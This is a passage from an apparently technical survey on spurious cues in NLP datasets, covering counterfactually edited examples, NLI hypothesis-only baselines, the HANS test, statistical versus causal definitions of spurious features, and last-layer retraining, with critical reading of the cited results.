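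But m still combines the effects of reversed cues with those of any oddities in how editors write. Kaushik and colleagues tested for such oddities by training classifiers to tell original from revised examples, because they worried that a model trained on both might recognise the two kinds and treat them differently. BERT identified revised reviews with 77.3% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. For NLI, there are two revised versions of each original, so always answering "revised" would score 66.7%. BERT scored 64.8% with revised premises and 69.7% with revised hypotheses.

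So BERT could hardly distinguish the revised premises from the originals, yet it lost 32.5 points on them. Strange wording is therefore a poor explanation for this drop. It could still explain the drop on the reviews, although BERT may have detected unusual combinations there, such as warm praise for a horror film, rather than clumsy writing. The NLI result also doesn't prove that the edits left no trace. When two-thirds of the examples have the same label, a classifier can pick up a weak signal and still do no better than always guessing that label.

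*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) measures odd wording more directly, using a language model that predicts hidden words from the words around them. It divides the model's penalty for poor predictions on the edited text by its penalty on the original. The ratio should be close to 1.0 if the two texts are equally fluent. A high ratio would be a warning, but this measure can't separate bad writing from unusual content any better than BERT can. A well-written sentence praising a dreadful-sounding film may contain words that are hard to predict.

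### Scores below chance

Noise or difficulty in a test lowers a model's accuracy towards chance. It is not obvious how either could lower accuracy well below chance, so a score that low needs a different explanation.

Kaushik and colleagues got such a score from a Bi-LSTM that saw only the hypothesis of each pair. Trained on 500,000 original hypotheses, it scored 69.0% on the original test pairs and 15.4% on the revised premises, where always choosing the most common label would give 34.6%. They attribute the low score to the same hypotheses recurring with conflicting labels. The formula from the previous section, (1 − a)/2, is not theirs, but it gives nearly the same score, 15.5%, when a is the 69.0% accuracy on the original pairs.

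The formula also works fairly well for weaker versions of the classifier. One version, trained on 8,300 original hypotheses, scored 60.2% on the original pairs. From that score, the formula predicts 19.9% on revised premises, and the classifier scored 20.5%. For a version trained on a mixture of original and revised pairs, the formula predicts 28.0%, and the classifier scored 25.8%. The formula is exact only if the test includes both revised versions of each original pair, and small differences in the test sets may account for the gaps.

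The 15.4% therefore follows from the 69.0% and the design of the test, so it isn't further evidence about the classifier. A classifier that reads only hypotheses must average one-third accuracy over an original pair and its two revised-premise versions, however well it does on the originals.

BERT, by contrast, scored 54.3% on revised premises after training on 500,000 pairs, far above the 4.8% that ignoring the premise would give. Its average over the three versions was 66.3%, twice what any hypothesis-only classifier can reach, so ignoring the premise can't fully explain its errors. These scores are compatible with BERT relying on the hypothesis alone in some pairs and using both sentences in others, or with it using the premise too crudely to detect a small edit.

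The hypothesis-only classifier also shows that an edited set can be too easy, because it scored 53.2% on the revised hypotheses without the premises. The workers who revised the hypotheses seem to have introduced many of the same cues as the original writers. A model that relies on such cues will score higher on the revised hypotheses than it should.

### Scores for people on both versions

In tests by Gardner and colleagues, people lost 0.4 points on film reviews and the model lost 9.6. On Quoref, people lost 6.8 points and the model 15.1. On PERSPECTRUM, the set of claims and arguments, people lost 1.2 and the model 4.6. On ROPES, which requires applying a passage about causes and effects to a new situation, people lost 3.0 and the model 15.2.

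If whatever makes the edited examples harder for people lowers a model's score by the same number of points, it explains about 4% of the model's loss on film reviews, 20% on ROPES, 26% on PERSPECTRUM and 45% on Quoref. These shares are rough because the people tested were researchers on the project and the tests used as few as 100 examples of each version. With scores around 94%, the margin of error on a difference between two samples of that size is roughly six or seven points, so a measured human loss of 0.4 points could reflect a real loss of several points.

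Average scores can also hide a difference between people and models. *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations* (Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2020) compared the two on short puzzles about pronouns. In "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so heavy", the reader must decide who "he" is. The researchers made seven kinds of edit that keep the answer the same, such as changing the tense or making the man and son plural. Three language models of the time, including BERT, were far more likely than people to switch their answer when a puzzle was edited. Yet accuracy fell by similar amounts on average for people and models, which alone would suggest that the edited puzzles were just harder.

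Abdou and colleagues also rechecked the 99 edited puzzles that most crowd workers had answered wrongly, which other studies could do too. They gave these puzzles to three linguistics students, who could also mark a puzzle as too ambiguous to solve. The students found 10 ambiguous and, by majority vote, answered 67 of the other 89 correctly, so faults in the puzzles did not explain most of the crowd workers' wrong answers.

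### Edits that leave the answer unchanged

A control set, made of edits that leave the correct answer unchanged, measures how much accuracy the tested model loses from editing alone, which human scores can't show. These edits should be of the same kind and size as the edits that change the answer. If accuracy falls equally on both, the change in the correct answer isn't causing the failure.

In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026) built a control of this sort for logic problems. They started with problems already translated into formal notation and changed one logical operator at a time, for example by replacing "or" with "and" or deleting a "not". A theorem prover then determined whether the correct answer had changed, so no one had to guess the new label, and a language model rewrote the affected English sentence to match. The same kind of edit therefore produced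 both the problems whose answers changed and those whose answers stayed the same.

On FOLIO, a set of logical reasoning problems, the open model Gemma 3 with 27 billion weights gained 3.6 points of accuracy when edits kept the answer the same and lost 23.3 when they changed it. The difference of about 27 points measures the effect of changing the answer much better than the loss alone. All seven models lost accuracy on the answer-changing edits, while changes on the answer-preserving edits ranged from a loss of 5.6 points to a gain of 5.9. On a second set of problems, about putting objects in order, three of the seven did no worse when the answer changed than when it stayed the same.

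Even a clean comparison of this kind doesn't show that a model kept its old answer. Gemma gave the original answer to 27.5% of the altered FOLIO problems. Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, lost almost as much accuracy as Gemma but repeated the original answer only 15.9% of the time, and Thatikonda and colleagues suggest that it simply had trouble reasoning about the altered problems. The samples are also small. All seven published FOLIO rates are multiples of 1/69, so they probably come from 69 altered problems.

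Control results need to be checked item by item, because individual answers can change while average accuracy stays about the same. In the experiments for *perturber*, swapping words for easily confused ones left each model's average accuracy almost unchanged but changed about fifty of its answers, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Gemma's average on FOLIO hardly changed after a first answer-preserving edit, but 16% of the edited problems went from right to wrong or the reverse. Some of the changed answers on any edited set will be due to this kind of instability.

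Examples that were deliberately made harder can't serve as a control. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had GPT-3.5 make NLI pairs more challenging while keeping the label, but no person checked that the labels still held. DistilBERT's accuracy fell from 86.3% to 57.4% on these pairs. Treating that drop as a control would wrongly cancel nearly all of the 32.5 points that BERT lost on revised premises.

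### Closeness to the decision boundary

Even when the labels are correct, the text is fluent and human scores are good, the choice of examples can still exaggerate a failure. A network turns each review into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Its last layer divides that space into a positive and a negative region, and the border between them is the model's decision boundary. A small edit that reverses the correct answer often puts the review close to where the boundary should be.

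The model's boundary might be slightly out of place, so that 2% of ordinary reviews and 20% of edited reviews fall between it and the correct boundary (both figures are made up). The model would then lose two points on an ordinary test and 20 points on the edited reviews. The errors are real, but the 20-point drop is a poor guide to how often the model will be wrong in normal use, and the misplaced boundary can explain it without a spurious cue. A boundary is more likely to be misplaced where there are few training examples to fix its position.

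Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, measured both closeness and the supply of nearby data. They kept pretrained networks fixed and trained only a simple final classifier on their output. For each point z, they estimated the distance to the boundary as

|g(z)| / ‖∇g(z)‖

where g is the gap between the scores of the two leading classes and the denominator is how steeply that gap changes. To measure local support, they took the distance from z to the 20th-nearest known example of the class on the other side. They then searched a limited region around each point for a place where the model's answer would flip.

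On IMDb reviews, classifiers built on BERT and on RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, had the same accuracy to two decimal places, but the share of reviews for which the search found a flip differed by 19 percentage points. Retraining only the final classifier on BERT's output, from different random starting values, changed that share by as much as 33 points without changing accuracy. Distance to the boundary predicted the search's success much better than accuracy did, and adding local support improved the prediction further.

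These results make the boundary explanation plausible, since a standard test evidently doesn't reveal where the boundary lies, but they don't show that the boundary explains the failures on edited reviews. Gemou and colleagues looked for any nearby point where the model's answer changed, whether or not the correct answer would change too, and such a point may not correspond to any text a person could write. A model whose answer flips easily might even do better on edits that reverse the correct answer. To test the explanation, researchers would have to check whether the model's errors on reviews that people have edited cluster near its boundary and far from its training examples.

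## Finding cues in the training data and testing whether the model uses them

If a model does badly on a sound test, a spurious cue is one obvious possible cause. The cue can explain the failure only if it appears in the training data and the model relies on it. Counting words can show that the cue is in the data but not that the model relies on it, because a network may make little use of a cue that a simpler program would depend on.

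### Labelling sentence pairs with half the input missing

The best-known evidence that datasets contain such cues dates from 2018, when Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues hid the premise of each NLI pair and trained a classifier on the hypothesis alone (*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*). The classifier, fastText, uses only single words and pairs of neighbouring words. The task should be impossible without the premise, since no one can tell whether "He is fishing" follows from a sentence they haven't seen. Poliak and colleagues ran similar experiments that year in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. According to Kaushik and colleagues, such classifiers label about 69% of SNLI pairs correctly, roughly twice what guessing would achieve.

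Gururangan and colleagues trace the cues to the way people wrote the data. Workers saw a premise and wrote a hypothesis for each label. One premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis is that there are at least three people on the dock. The neutral one adds that she is selling the sticks "to help provide for her family", and the contradiction is that she is "not taking money" for them. Leaving out detail is an easy way to write something that must be true, adding a motive is an easy way to write something that may be true, and using "not" is the easiest way to contradict the premise. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* notes that negation words don't correlate with contradiction in this way in text people produce under more natural conditions.

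Researchers still use SNLI, and the cues are still in it. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the words that a hypothesis-only model associates most with contradiction. The model's average confidence was 0.84 for contradictions, 0.62 for neutral hypotheses and 0.58 for entailments, so the cues are much stronger for contradiction than for the other labels. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on NLI data generated by language models instead of crowd workers. Classifiers trained on one model's data did much better on other models' data than on SNLI, which suggests that data from different models contains some of the same cues.

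A classifier given only the hypothesis has to rely on cues in it, so its success doesn't show that a model given both sentences relies on them too. *HypoNLI* (2020) offers a rough check by comparing the full model's accuracy on pairs that are easy and hard for a hypothesis-only model. A large gap suggests that the full model uses the cues, but pairs without the usual cues may also be harder for other reasons.

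### Word overlap and the HANS test

The other classic NLI cue depends on both sentences. In many training pairs, the hypothesis reuses the premise's words and is entailed by it. A model could learn to answer "entailment" whenever the words match. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a test called HANS to check whether models do this. In every HANS pair, all the hypothesis's words come from the premise, but only some of the hypotheses are entailed. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor" but not "The doctor paid the actor".

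In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) trained two models on MNLI, an NLI dataset drawn from several kinds of writing. They tested the models on HANS and on ordinary MNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words appear in the premise.

| Model | HANS: entailed | HANS: not entailed | MNLI, high overlap: entailed | MNLI, high overlap: not entailed |
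|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 99.2% | 12.9% | 96.4% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa (large) | 99.9% | 56.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

RoBERTa appears to rely heavily on overlap on HANS, but hardly at all on the MNLI pairs. Joshi and colleagues explain that HANS also requires knowledge of constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives and sentences beginning with "Probably". A low score may therefore mean that the model hasn't learned the construction.

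This explanation fits RoBERTa better than BERT. An unfamiliar construction could lead a model to guess, but BERT answered "entailment" for about seven in eight of the pairs where that was wrong. Something must have biased it towards that answer, most likely overlap.

HANS scores also vary widely with the kind of sentence. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested a smaller RoBERTa on pairs where the premise does not entail the hypothesis. The model scored 80.5% when the hypothesis merely reuses words from the premise, but 30.2% when it copies an unbroken stretch of the premise, as when the premise is "The lawyer near the judge slept" and the hypothesis is "The judge slept". In both groups, every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, so word overlap alone can't explain the difference.

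### Training on what the editors left alone

When someone edits a film review to reverse its opinion, the edits show which words were changed and which were left alone. Kaushik and colleagues deleted the changed words from the original training reviews, trained their five classifiers on the remaining text and tested them on intact original reviews. Guessing would score 50%. Naive Bayes scored 59.1%, the support vector machine 57.8%, the Bi-LSTM 60.2%, ELMo 50.3% and BERT 49.2%.

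On 488 test reviews, scores from random guessing have a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. The first three classifiers scored more than three standard deviations above chance, so they had evidently learned something from the leftover text. Kaushik and colleagues describe BERT as worse than random guessing, but it scored only four reviews below chance, which is well within one standard deviation.

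The leftover text predicts the label eight to ten points above chance, and some of that margin may come from genuine expressions of opinion. If a worker reversed a review just by inserting a phrase, such as the one about watching past 10 minutes, there was nothing to delete, and the original opinion stayed in the training text. Kaushik and colleagues find the result notable because they consider the leftover text compatible with the opposite opinion too. That claim is a little too strong for reviews reversed in this way.

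Their list of seemingly irrelevant words has a similar problem. Besides "horror" and "romantic", it includes "lives" and "both" as positive signs and "minutes", "script" and "even" as negative ones. They write that editors never changed these words, but their table of edits lists "even" among the ten words editors most often removed when making a negative review positive. "Horror" is still a good example of an irrelevant word, but the boundary between irrelevant words and weak signs of opinion is less clear than the list suggests.

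BERT's score of 49.2% fits its small loss on the edited reviews, since a model that learns little from the text outside the edits should be misled less by it. But ELMo also learned nothing from that text and still lost 15 points on the edited reviews. Both models were trained on text with gaps and tested on text without them, which may have lowered their scores for unrelated reasons. The experiment shows that the data contain cues outside the edited words, but not which models use them when the whole review is available.

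### Should any single word predict the label?

It would help to have a way of finding cues without relying on someone's intuition about which words are irrelevant. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a drastic one. They argue that in a language-understanding task, no single feature should carry any information about the label. They call a task that meets this condition a competency problem. With two labels y and a feature xᵢ, such as the presence of a particular word, the condition is

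p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every i

Even "amazing" counts as spurious under this rule, because a competent reader knows it can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence and doesn't judge a review by that word alone. Gardner and colleagues accept that the word is useful for sorting real reviews, but they regard it as a distraction that researchers should control for when testing whether a machine understands how people express opinions.

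They also offer a simple model of how such correlations arise. Start with a balanced pool in which half of the examples containing a word are positive. A person drawing examples from the pool throws back each negative one containing that word with probability r. For every positive example that survives, 1 − r negative ones do, so the positive share becomes

1 / (2 − r)

This share doesn't depend on how many examples the person collects, so more data from the same source won't dilute the bias but will make it easier to detect. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the outcome looks similar, not that people write datasets this way.

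To detect the bias, they compare the observed share p̂ among n occurrences of a word with the share p₀ expected without bias:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Take a made-up word that occurs in 200 reviews, 130 of them positive. Then p̂ is 0.65 and p₀ is 0.5, and

z = 0.15 / √(0.25/200) ≈ 4.2

The observed share is 4.2 standard deviations above the average for an unbiased word. In the model of biased collection, a share that high corresponds to discarding about 46% of the negative reviews that contain the word.

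A z of 4.2 would be very strong evidence if this were the only word tested, but a researcher who tests thousands of words will find some large values by luck. For SNLI, with a vocabulary of 28,000 words, Gardner and colleagues divided their 1% significance level by the number of words, which raises the threshold for z to nearly 5. The made-up word falls short of that, though with the same 65% share it would pass after about 275 occurrences. A word with a share of only 51% would pass after about 61,500. A high z therefore means that a correlation is unlikely to be luck, but the correlation may still be weak.

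On SNLI, where p₀ is one third, very many words exceeded the threshold. "To" and "for" had the highest scores for neutral pairs, and "there" had the highest for entailment. All three appear in the hypotheses about the bamboo seller. Earlier studies had ranked words by how strongly they predict a label, which favours rare, highly predictive words like "nobody" and overlooks common words that are only slightly predictive. The scores are somewhat inflated because Gardner and colleagues counted repeated uses of a word within one example separately.

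Gardner and colleagues then tested whether trained models had learned these associations between words and labels. They gave each model a single word, once as the premise and once as the hypothesis, with the other left empty, and averaged the probabilities it assigned to a label. For an ALBERT model (a compact relative of BERT) trained on SNLI, they compared the 50 words with the highest z for each label with the 50 lowest. The average probability of the label was higher for the high-z words by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For a RoBERTa model trained on RTE, a much smaller entailment dataset, the difference was 2.2 points. This shows that the models learn the word statistics, but Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural and that a model may treat the same word differently in a sentence.

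The test is also relevant to the parser that got both sentences right in only 17.3% of edited pairs. Many of the verb-preposition combinations in those pairs scored above or close to the threshold in a standard set of training sentences, which may explain the parser's fixed preferences. But some high scores reflect grammar. After "have", a phrase beginning with "of" hardly ever belongs to the verb, and Gardner and colleagues say this correlation is not an artefact. The exception is reasonable, but it is awkward for the claim that all simple correlations are spurious.

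### The statistical and causal meanings of "spurious"

Eisenstein (2022) objects in *Informativeness and Invariance* that the rule puts very different correlations in the same category. Suppose "pizza" and "amazing" both predict praise in a set of restaurant reviews. Reviewers who dislike pizza are easy to imagine, but reviewers who use "amazing" as a complaint are not. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "The pizza was amazing" leaves the opinion unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

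Eisenstein works this out in a toy language where every sentence names a dish, followed by "was" or "wasn't" and an adjective. Half of the sentences are positive. The parameter α measures how closely praise goes with pizza and criticism with sushi, and a share (1 + α)/2 of the pizza sentences are positive. At α = 0.3 this is 65%, the same as for the made-up word above. If researchers balance the data so that α is zero, the dish no longer predicts whether a sentence is positive.

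"Delicious" is harder to neutralise. Suppose writers use "wasn't" in 10% of positive sentences ("The pizza wasn't disappointing") and 10% of negative ones ("The sushi wasn't delicious"). Then 90% of sentences with a favourable adjective are positive, even though the writers have shown no bias. To make both the adjective and the verb uninformative, writers would have to use "wasn't" in exactly half of positive sentences and half of negative ones. No one writes this way, and a richer grammar would add more conditions. Eisenstein concludes that real text will almost never meet the requirement.

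Even if it did, changing either "wasn't" or "delicious" would still reverse the opinion, although neither word predicts the label by itself in the perfectly balanced text. The two meanings of "spurious" are therefore not equivalent.

| Word and setting | Does the word alone predict the label? | Would changing it change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| "Pizza", where praise goes with pizza | Yes | No |
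| "Delicious", in ordinary reviews | Yes | Yes |
| "Wasn't", in perfectly balanced text | No | Yes |

"Pizza" and "delicious" are both spurious under the statistical definition, but only "pizza" is spurious under the causal one. Researchers can apply the statistical definition using only counts, but to apply the causal one they must know the task well enough to say that the dish is irrelevant to the opinion. Eisenstein thinks they can't avoid relying on this knowledge and should concentrate on cues that meet both definitions.

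His argument creates a difficulty for the most famous artefact in the field, the word "not" in a hypothesis. It predicts contradiction, but deleting it usually changes the correct answer, so it isn't spurious on the causal definition. Joshi and colleagues deal with such cases using two probabilities. A feature's probability of necessity is the chance that an example's label would change if something else replaced the feature. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. The title "Titanic" in a film review scores zero on both. "Not" has a high necessity for contradiction but a low sufficiency, since many true sentences contain it. They call any feature spurious to the extent that it is not sufficient, but admit that this may be too strict, because context can modify the effect of almost any word.

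A researcher can test whether a model relies on "Titanic" by changing the title and checking whether the answer stays the same. This test doesn't work for "not", because removing that word should change a good model's answer. For "not", the researcher has to keep the word and change the rest so that the label changes, as Kaushik's workers did when they revised the premise and left the hypothesis alone.

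The dispute matters less than it seems to for explaining failures on edited examples. "Horror" in an edited review and "not" in a pair with a rewritten premise can mislead a model in the same way, although only "not" is relevant to its task.

### Removing a cue and measuring the change in prediction

*UNMASK* describes an automatic procedure for finding cues and testing whether a model uses them. Ravuru and Srivastava gave GPT-4o 5,000 MNLI training pairs in batches, without labels, and asked it for surface patterns that recur in the examples but aren't essential to the task. GPT-4o had to write each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair, such as a check for "no" or "never" in the hypothesis. A computer can then apply the pattern to every example in the same way.

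GPT-4o generated 625 patterns. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 172. Ravuru and Srivastava then used odds ratios to test which patterns were associated with a particular label. The odds ratio is the odds of the label among pairs with the pattern, divided by the odds among pairs without it. A pattern needed an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and had to pass a significance test corrected for the number of comparisons, first on 70% of the pairs and again on the other 30%. Of the patterns that passed, they kept the ten that scored best on a combination of odds ratio, coverage and precision.

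Next came a check on the models' errors. When a pair had the pattern but a different correct label, did the model still predict the pattern's usual label unusually often? For both BERT and RoBERTa, the answer was yes for all ten patterns. That could still happen because of something else those pairs have in common, so the last step was to intervene. GPT-4o rewrote pairs to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The code checked that the pattern had gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, labelled the new pair without seeing the intended answer. The measure is

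Δp = p(label | rewritten pair) − p(label | original pair)

where "label" is the one that goes with the pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava counted a pattern as used if the average probability fell by more than 3 points and the fall was significant at the 1% level. They trained each model three times, and the verdicts were the same each time. BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa six. The table gives six of the ten; the changes are BERT's, in percentage points.

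| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Pairs tested | Average Δp | Counted as used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
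| Opposed absolute words, such as "all" and "nothing" | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

The procedure found word overlap and negation without anyone naming them in advance, which is good evidence that it works. The nine patterns cover only three kinds of cue. Three are versions of word overlap, five concern negation or absolute words, and one is hypothesis length. RoBERTa's six patterns cover the same three kinds. The models therefore differ less than the counts of nine and six suggest, and for some patterns the difference is based on fewer than 80 pairs.

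Ravuru and Srivastava are right that a strong cue in the data need not be a cue for the model, but the pattern with an odds ratio of 10, which they take as a sign of this, doesn't establish it. BERT's average change for this pattern, −7.4 points, is close to the −7.9 for negation words, which passed the test easily because they had 421 pairs. This pattern had 27, and they put the chance of detecting an effect of the observed size at 34%. That figure fits a 5% significance level. At the 1% level they set for this step, the chance would be about 15%, and a reasonably reliable test would need about 120 pairs.

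Another reason for doubt is that nearly every pair that matches this pattern also matches the one for opposed absolute words, which BERT did use. It would be odd for BERT to respond to "all" against "nothing" but not to "all" against "none". Whether BERT uses this pattern is best treated as undecided.

The rewritten pairs can make a cue's effect look larger or smaller than it is. When a pair contained several patterns, GPT-4o removed them together, so the change in probability can exceed what any one of them contributes. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge this, and also that a rewrite can't keep everything else fixed. Some rewrites also leave much of the cue in place. Their sample edit changes a hypothesis that "neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples" may take a certain form into one that these temples "cannot" use it. The code counts the negation as removed because its list of negation words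 includes "can't" but not "cannot".

Some rewrites may also have changed the correct label by mistake. A human reviewer checked 50 rewritten NLI pairs and found that 45 clearly kept their label. The other five were borderline, for example because "never" had become "rarely". If a tenth of the rewrites changed the label, a perfect model would lower the probability it gives the original label by up to 10 points on average without using the cue. That is as large as several of the effects in the table. RoBERTa received the same rewrites, and its probability moved by less than 3 points on the patterns that only BERT used, which suggests that changed labels explain little of BERT's effect on those patterns. This check isn't possible for the patterns that both models used.

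The pairs came from the models' own training data, where a model may be unusually confident, and any rewording might reduce that confidence. A control that reworded the same pairs but kept the pattern would show how much of the drop comes from rewording.

### Why no sentiment pattern counted as used

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the procedure on BERT sentiment classifiers for IMDb and SST-2. It selected ten patterns for each dataset, with average odds ratios of about 5. Five of the SST-2 patterns and eight of the IMDb patterns occurred often enough for the removal test, and BERT used none of them. The average changes were −0.3 and −0.7 points. These results come from a single training run on each dataset.

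This null result doesn't show that sentiment classifiers avoid relying on cues in their training data. Every pattern tested was a list of sentiment words, such as "superb", "excellent" and "wonderful", or "stupid" and "crap". An edit that removes "excellent" but keeps the review positive must leave or insert other praise, which the classifier can use instead. A model that relied only on sentiment words would therefore pass the test. Ravuru and Srivastava say they expected the null result because such words are simply how a review expresses its label, which is reasonable. But the result doesn't support their claim elsewhere that the models have "learned to ignore" these correlations.

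The test also did not cover cues like "horror". The method selects patterns that strongly predict the label, and a genre word is unlikely to predict it as strongly as "excellent" does. None of the ten IMDb patterns includes a genre word, so the result is not evidence about why classifiers fail on edited horror reviews.

A result on a different task makes the conclusion about sentiment harder to interpret. For CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, the procedure selected a pattern for insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Insults express toxicity much as "excellent" expresses praise. Yet removing them lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 66.8 points, the largest fall for any pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava list this pattern among the spurious cues that the model exploits. Perhaps a comment is often toxic because of one insult, while many words in a review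 express the same opinion. If so, the test measures both whether the model was right to use a word and how much other evidence remains after the word is removed.

The procedure can only find patterns that a line of code can express. Ravuru and Srivastava note that this excludes topic, style and anything else that requires understanding the text. They also used the confirmed patterns to retrain the models, but whether retraining repairs the models is a separate question.

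### Keeping the cue and changing the answer

The rewrites in *UNMASK* keep the correct label, so they test for oversensitivity. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested for undersensitivity to find out whether models trained on data full of hypothesis cues disregard the premise.

Srikanth and Rudinger selected examples that a model without access to the context (the premise, in NLI) had labelled correctly, so the rest of the input must have contained a usable cue. They then edited the context to change the correct label and left the cue as it was. A model that followed the cue would give the old answer. They did the same for δ-NLI, a related task that asks whether a new piece of information makes a hypothesis more or less likely. The RoBERTa models trained on the full input often overrode the cue and used the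 edited context. Srikanth and Rudinger also tested whether the context made a model trained on the full input more confident in the right answer even when the cue was enough to predict it.

They conclude that a hypothesis-only score describes the dataset, not the model trained on it. A classifier trained without the premise has to rely on cues in the hypothesis, but a model given both sentences can also use the premise. The scores of Kaushik's BERT on revised premises agree with this, because they were far too high for a model that ignored the premise.

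*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the experiment to more tasks and datasets, and to models that learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. It found that models trained on the full input may still rely on such cues, depending on the task and the dataset. A finding that RoBERTa attends to the premise on SNLI is therefore weak evidence about other models or datasets.

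*UNMASK* and Srikanth and Rudinger's experiments are easier to reconcile if a cue influences the model's answer without determining it. A shift of 8 or 10 points doesn't change the answer when the premise is clear, but it can when the remaining evidence is nearly even, as it may be after a small edit. Researchers could test this by checking which wrong labels a model chooses on edited premises. If the unchanged hypothesis causes the errors, they should fall mainly on the label that a hypothesis-only classifier would choose. If the errors come only from difficulty with the new premise, they should be spread more evenly over the two wrong labels.

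## Looking inside the network for missing or unused information

When a model wrongly keeps its old answer after an edit, its activations may not encode what the edit changed, or they may encode the change but it has too little effect on the answer. We can't tell which from behaviour alone, because both faults produce the same mistake.

Write h(x) for the list of numbers into which a network turns a text x, known as its representation. With two labels, the last layer's answer depends on whether

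w · h(x) + b

is positive or negative, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Suppose an editor reverses the opinion in review x to produce x′. If h(x′) is practically the same as h(x), the information is missing, and no reasonable choice of w and b will give the two reviews different answers. If h(x′) clearly differs from h(x), but w · (h(x′) − h(x)) is too small to change the sign, the information is there and the last layer underuses it. In that case a new last layer should repair the failure.

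If a new last layer doesn't help, the result is harder to interpret, because the information could be present in an earlier layer and lost before the last one, or it could remain in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

### Refitting only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, turned this prediction into a test:

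1. Train the network in the usual way on data that contain a spurious cue.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze all the others.
3. Sort some labelled examples into groups by label and cue, and take the same number from each group, so that the cue no longer predicts the label.
4. Run these examples through the frozen layers and fit a new w and b to the resulting representations.
5. Measure accuracy separately for each group. The lowest figure is the worst-group accuracy.

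One of their datasets, Waterbirds, consists of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Bird and background disagree in only 240 of the 4,795 training images. After ordinary training, a network had an average accuracy of 98.1%, but only 74.9% on its worst group. Replacing the last layer with a new one raised accuracy on the worst group to 92.9% and lowered the average to 94.2%.

The network could not have learned much about birds from the balanced images, because worst-group accuracy was only 35.6% when Kirichenko and colleagues used them to retrain every layer from scratch. The frozen layers must therefore have supplied most of the information. That information need not have come from Waterbirds, because the network had already been trained on ImageNet. A network trained only on ImageNet and then given a new last layer reached 88.7%. Without ImageNet training, a new last layer raised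 worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to only 53.9%.

The test also worked on text. For BERT on MNLI, with groups defined by the label and by whether the hypothesis contains a negation word, retraining only the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 65.9% to 74.7%. That is about three-quarters of the gain from Group DRO, which trains the whole network with extra weight on the groups it does worst on and reached 77.7%.

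Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, compared ordinary training with methods designed to improve accuracy on the groups where a network performs worst. Once they had refitted the last layer, the representations from ordinary training were nearly as good as those from the specialized methods. The network's design and pretraining had a large effect on the quality of the representations.

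### Opposite results on toxic comments and NLI

Ravuru and Srivastava ran the same test using patterns that GPT-4o wrote, which let them define the groups without human labelling. On CivilComments, they measured accuracy for each combination of a label and an identity mentioned in the comment. A new last layer raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% and RoBERTa's from 55.7% to 72.1%.

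On NLI, the new last layer lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs by 3.4 points and made it no more robust. Its accuracy on the worst group fell from 62.1% to 37.9%. Training the whole network with reweighted examples did help. In this method, a small auxiliary model receives only the cue patterns as input, and examples it can label confidently get less weight in the main network's training. Further weights balance the combinations of cue and label. This raised BERT's accuracy on HANS, the word-overlap test, from 52.4% to 65.0%.

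It isn't certain that the fault lies in the last layer for toxic comments, or that it lies deeper in the network for NLI. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest something close to this, arguing that BERT already separates toxic from harmless comments well before the last layer, but that the NLI cues are spread across three labels in a way that a last layer can't reweight.

The gain on toxic comments may come partly from b instead of w. About 11% of the training comments are toxic, compared with roughly half of a balanced set, so the new last layer will predict "toxic" more often even if it uses every cue as before. That would help because the original BERT did worst on toxic comments that mention Christians. When Ravuru and Srivastava defined the groups by insults alone, without identity terms, average worst-group accuracy still rose to 64.8%, although the results varied a great deal between training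 runs. Refitting only b would show how much of the 12.9-point gain comes from b.

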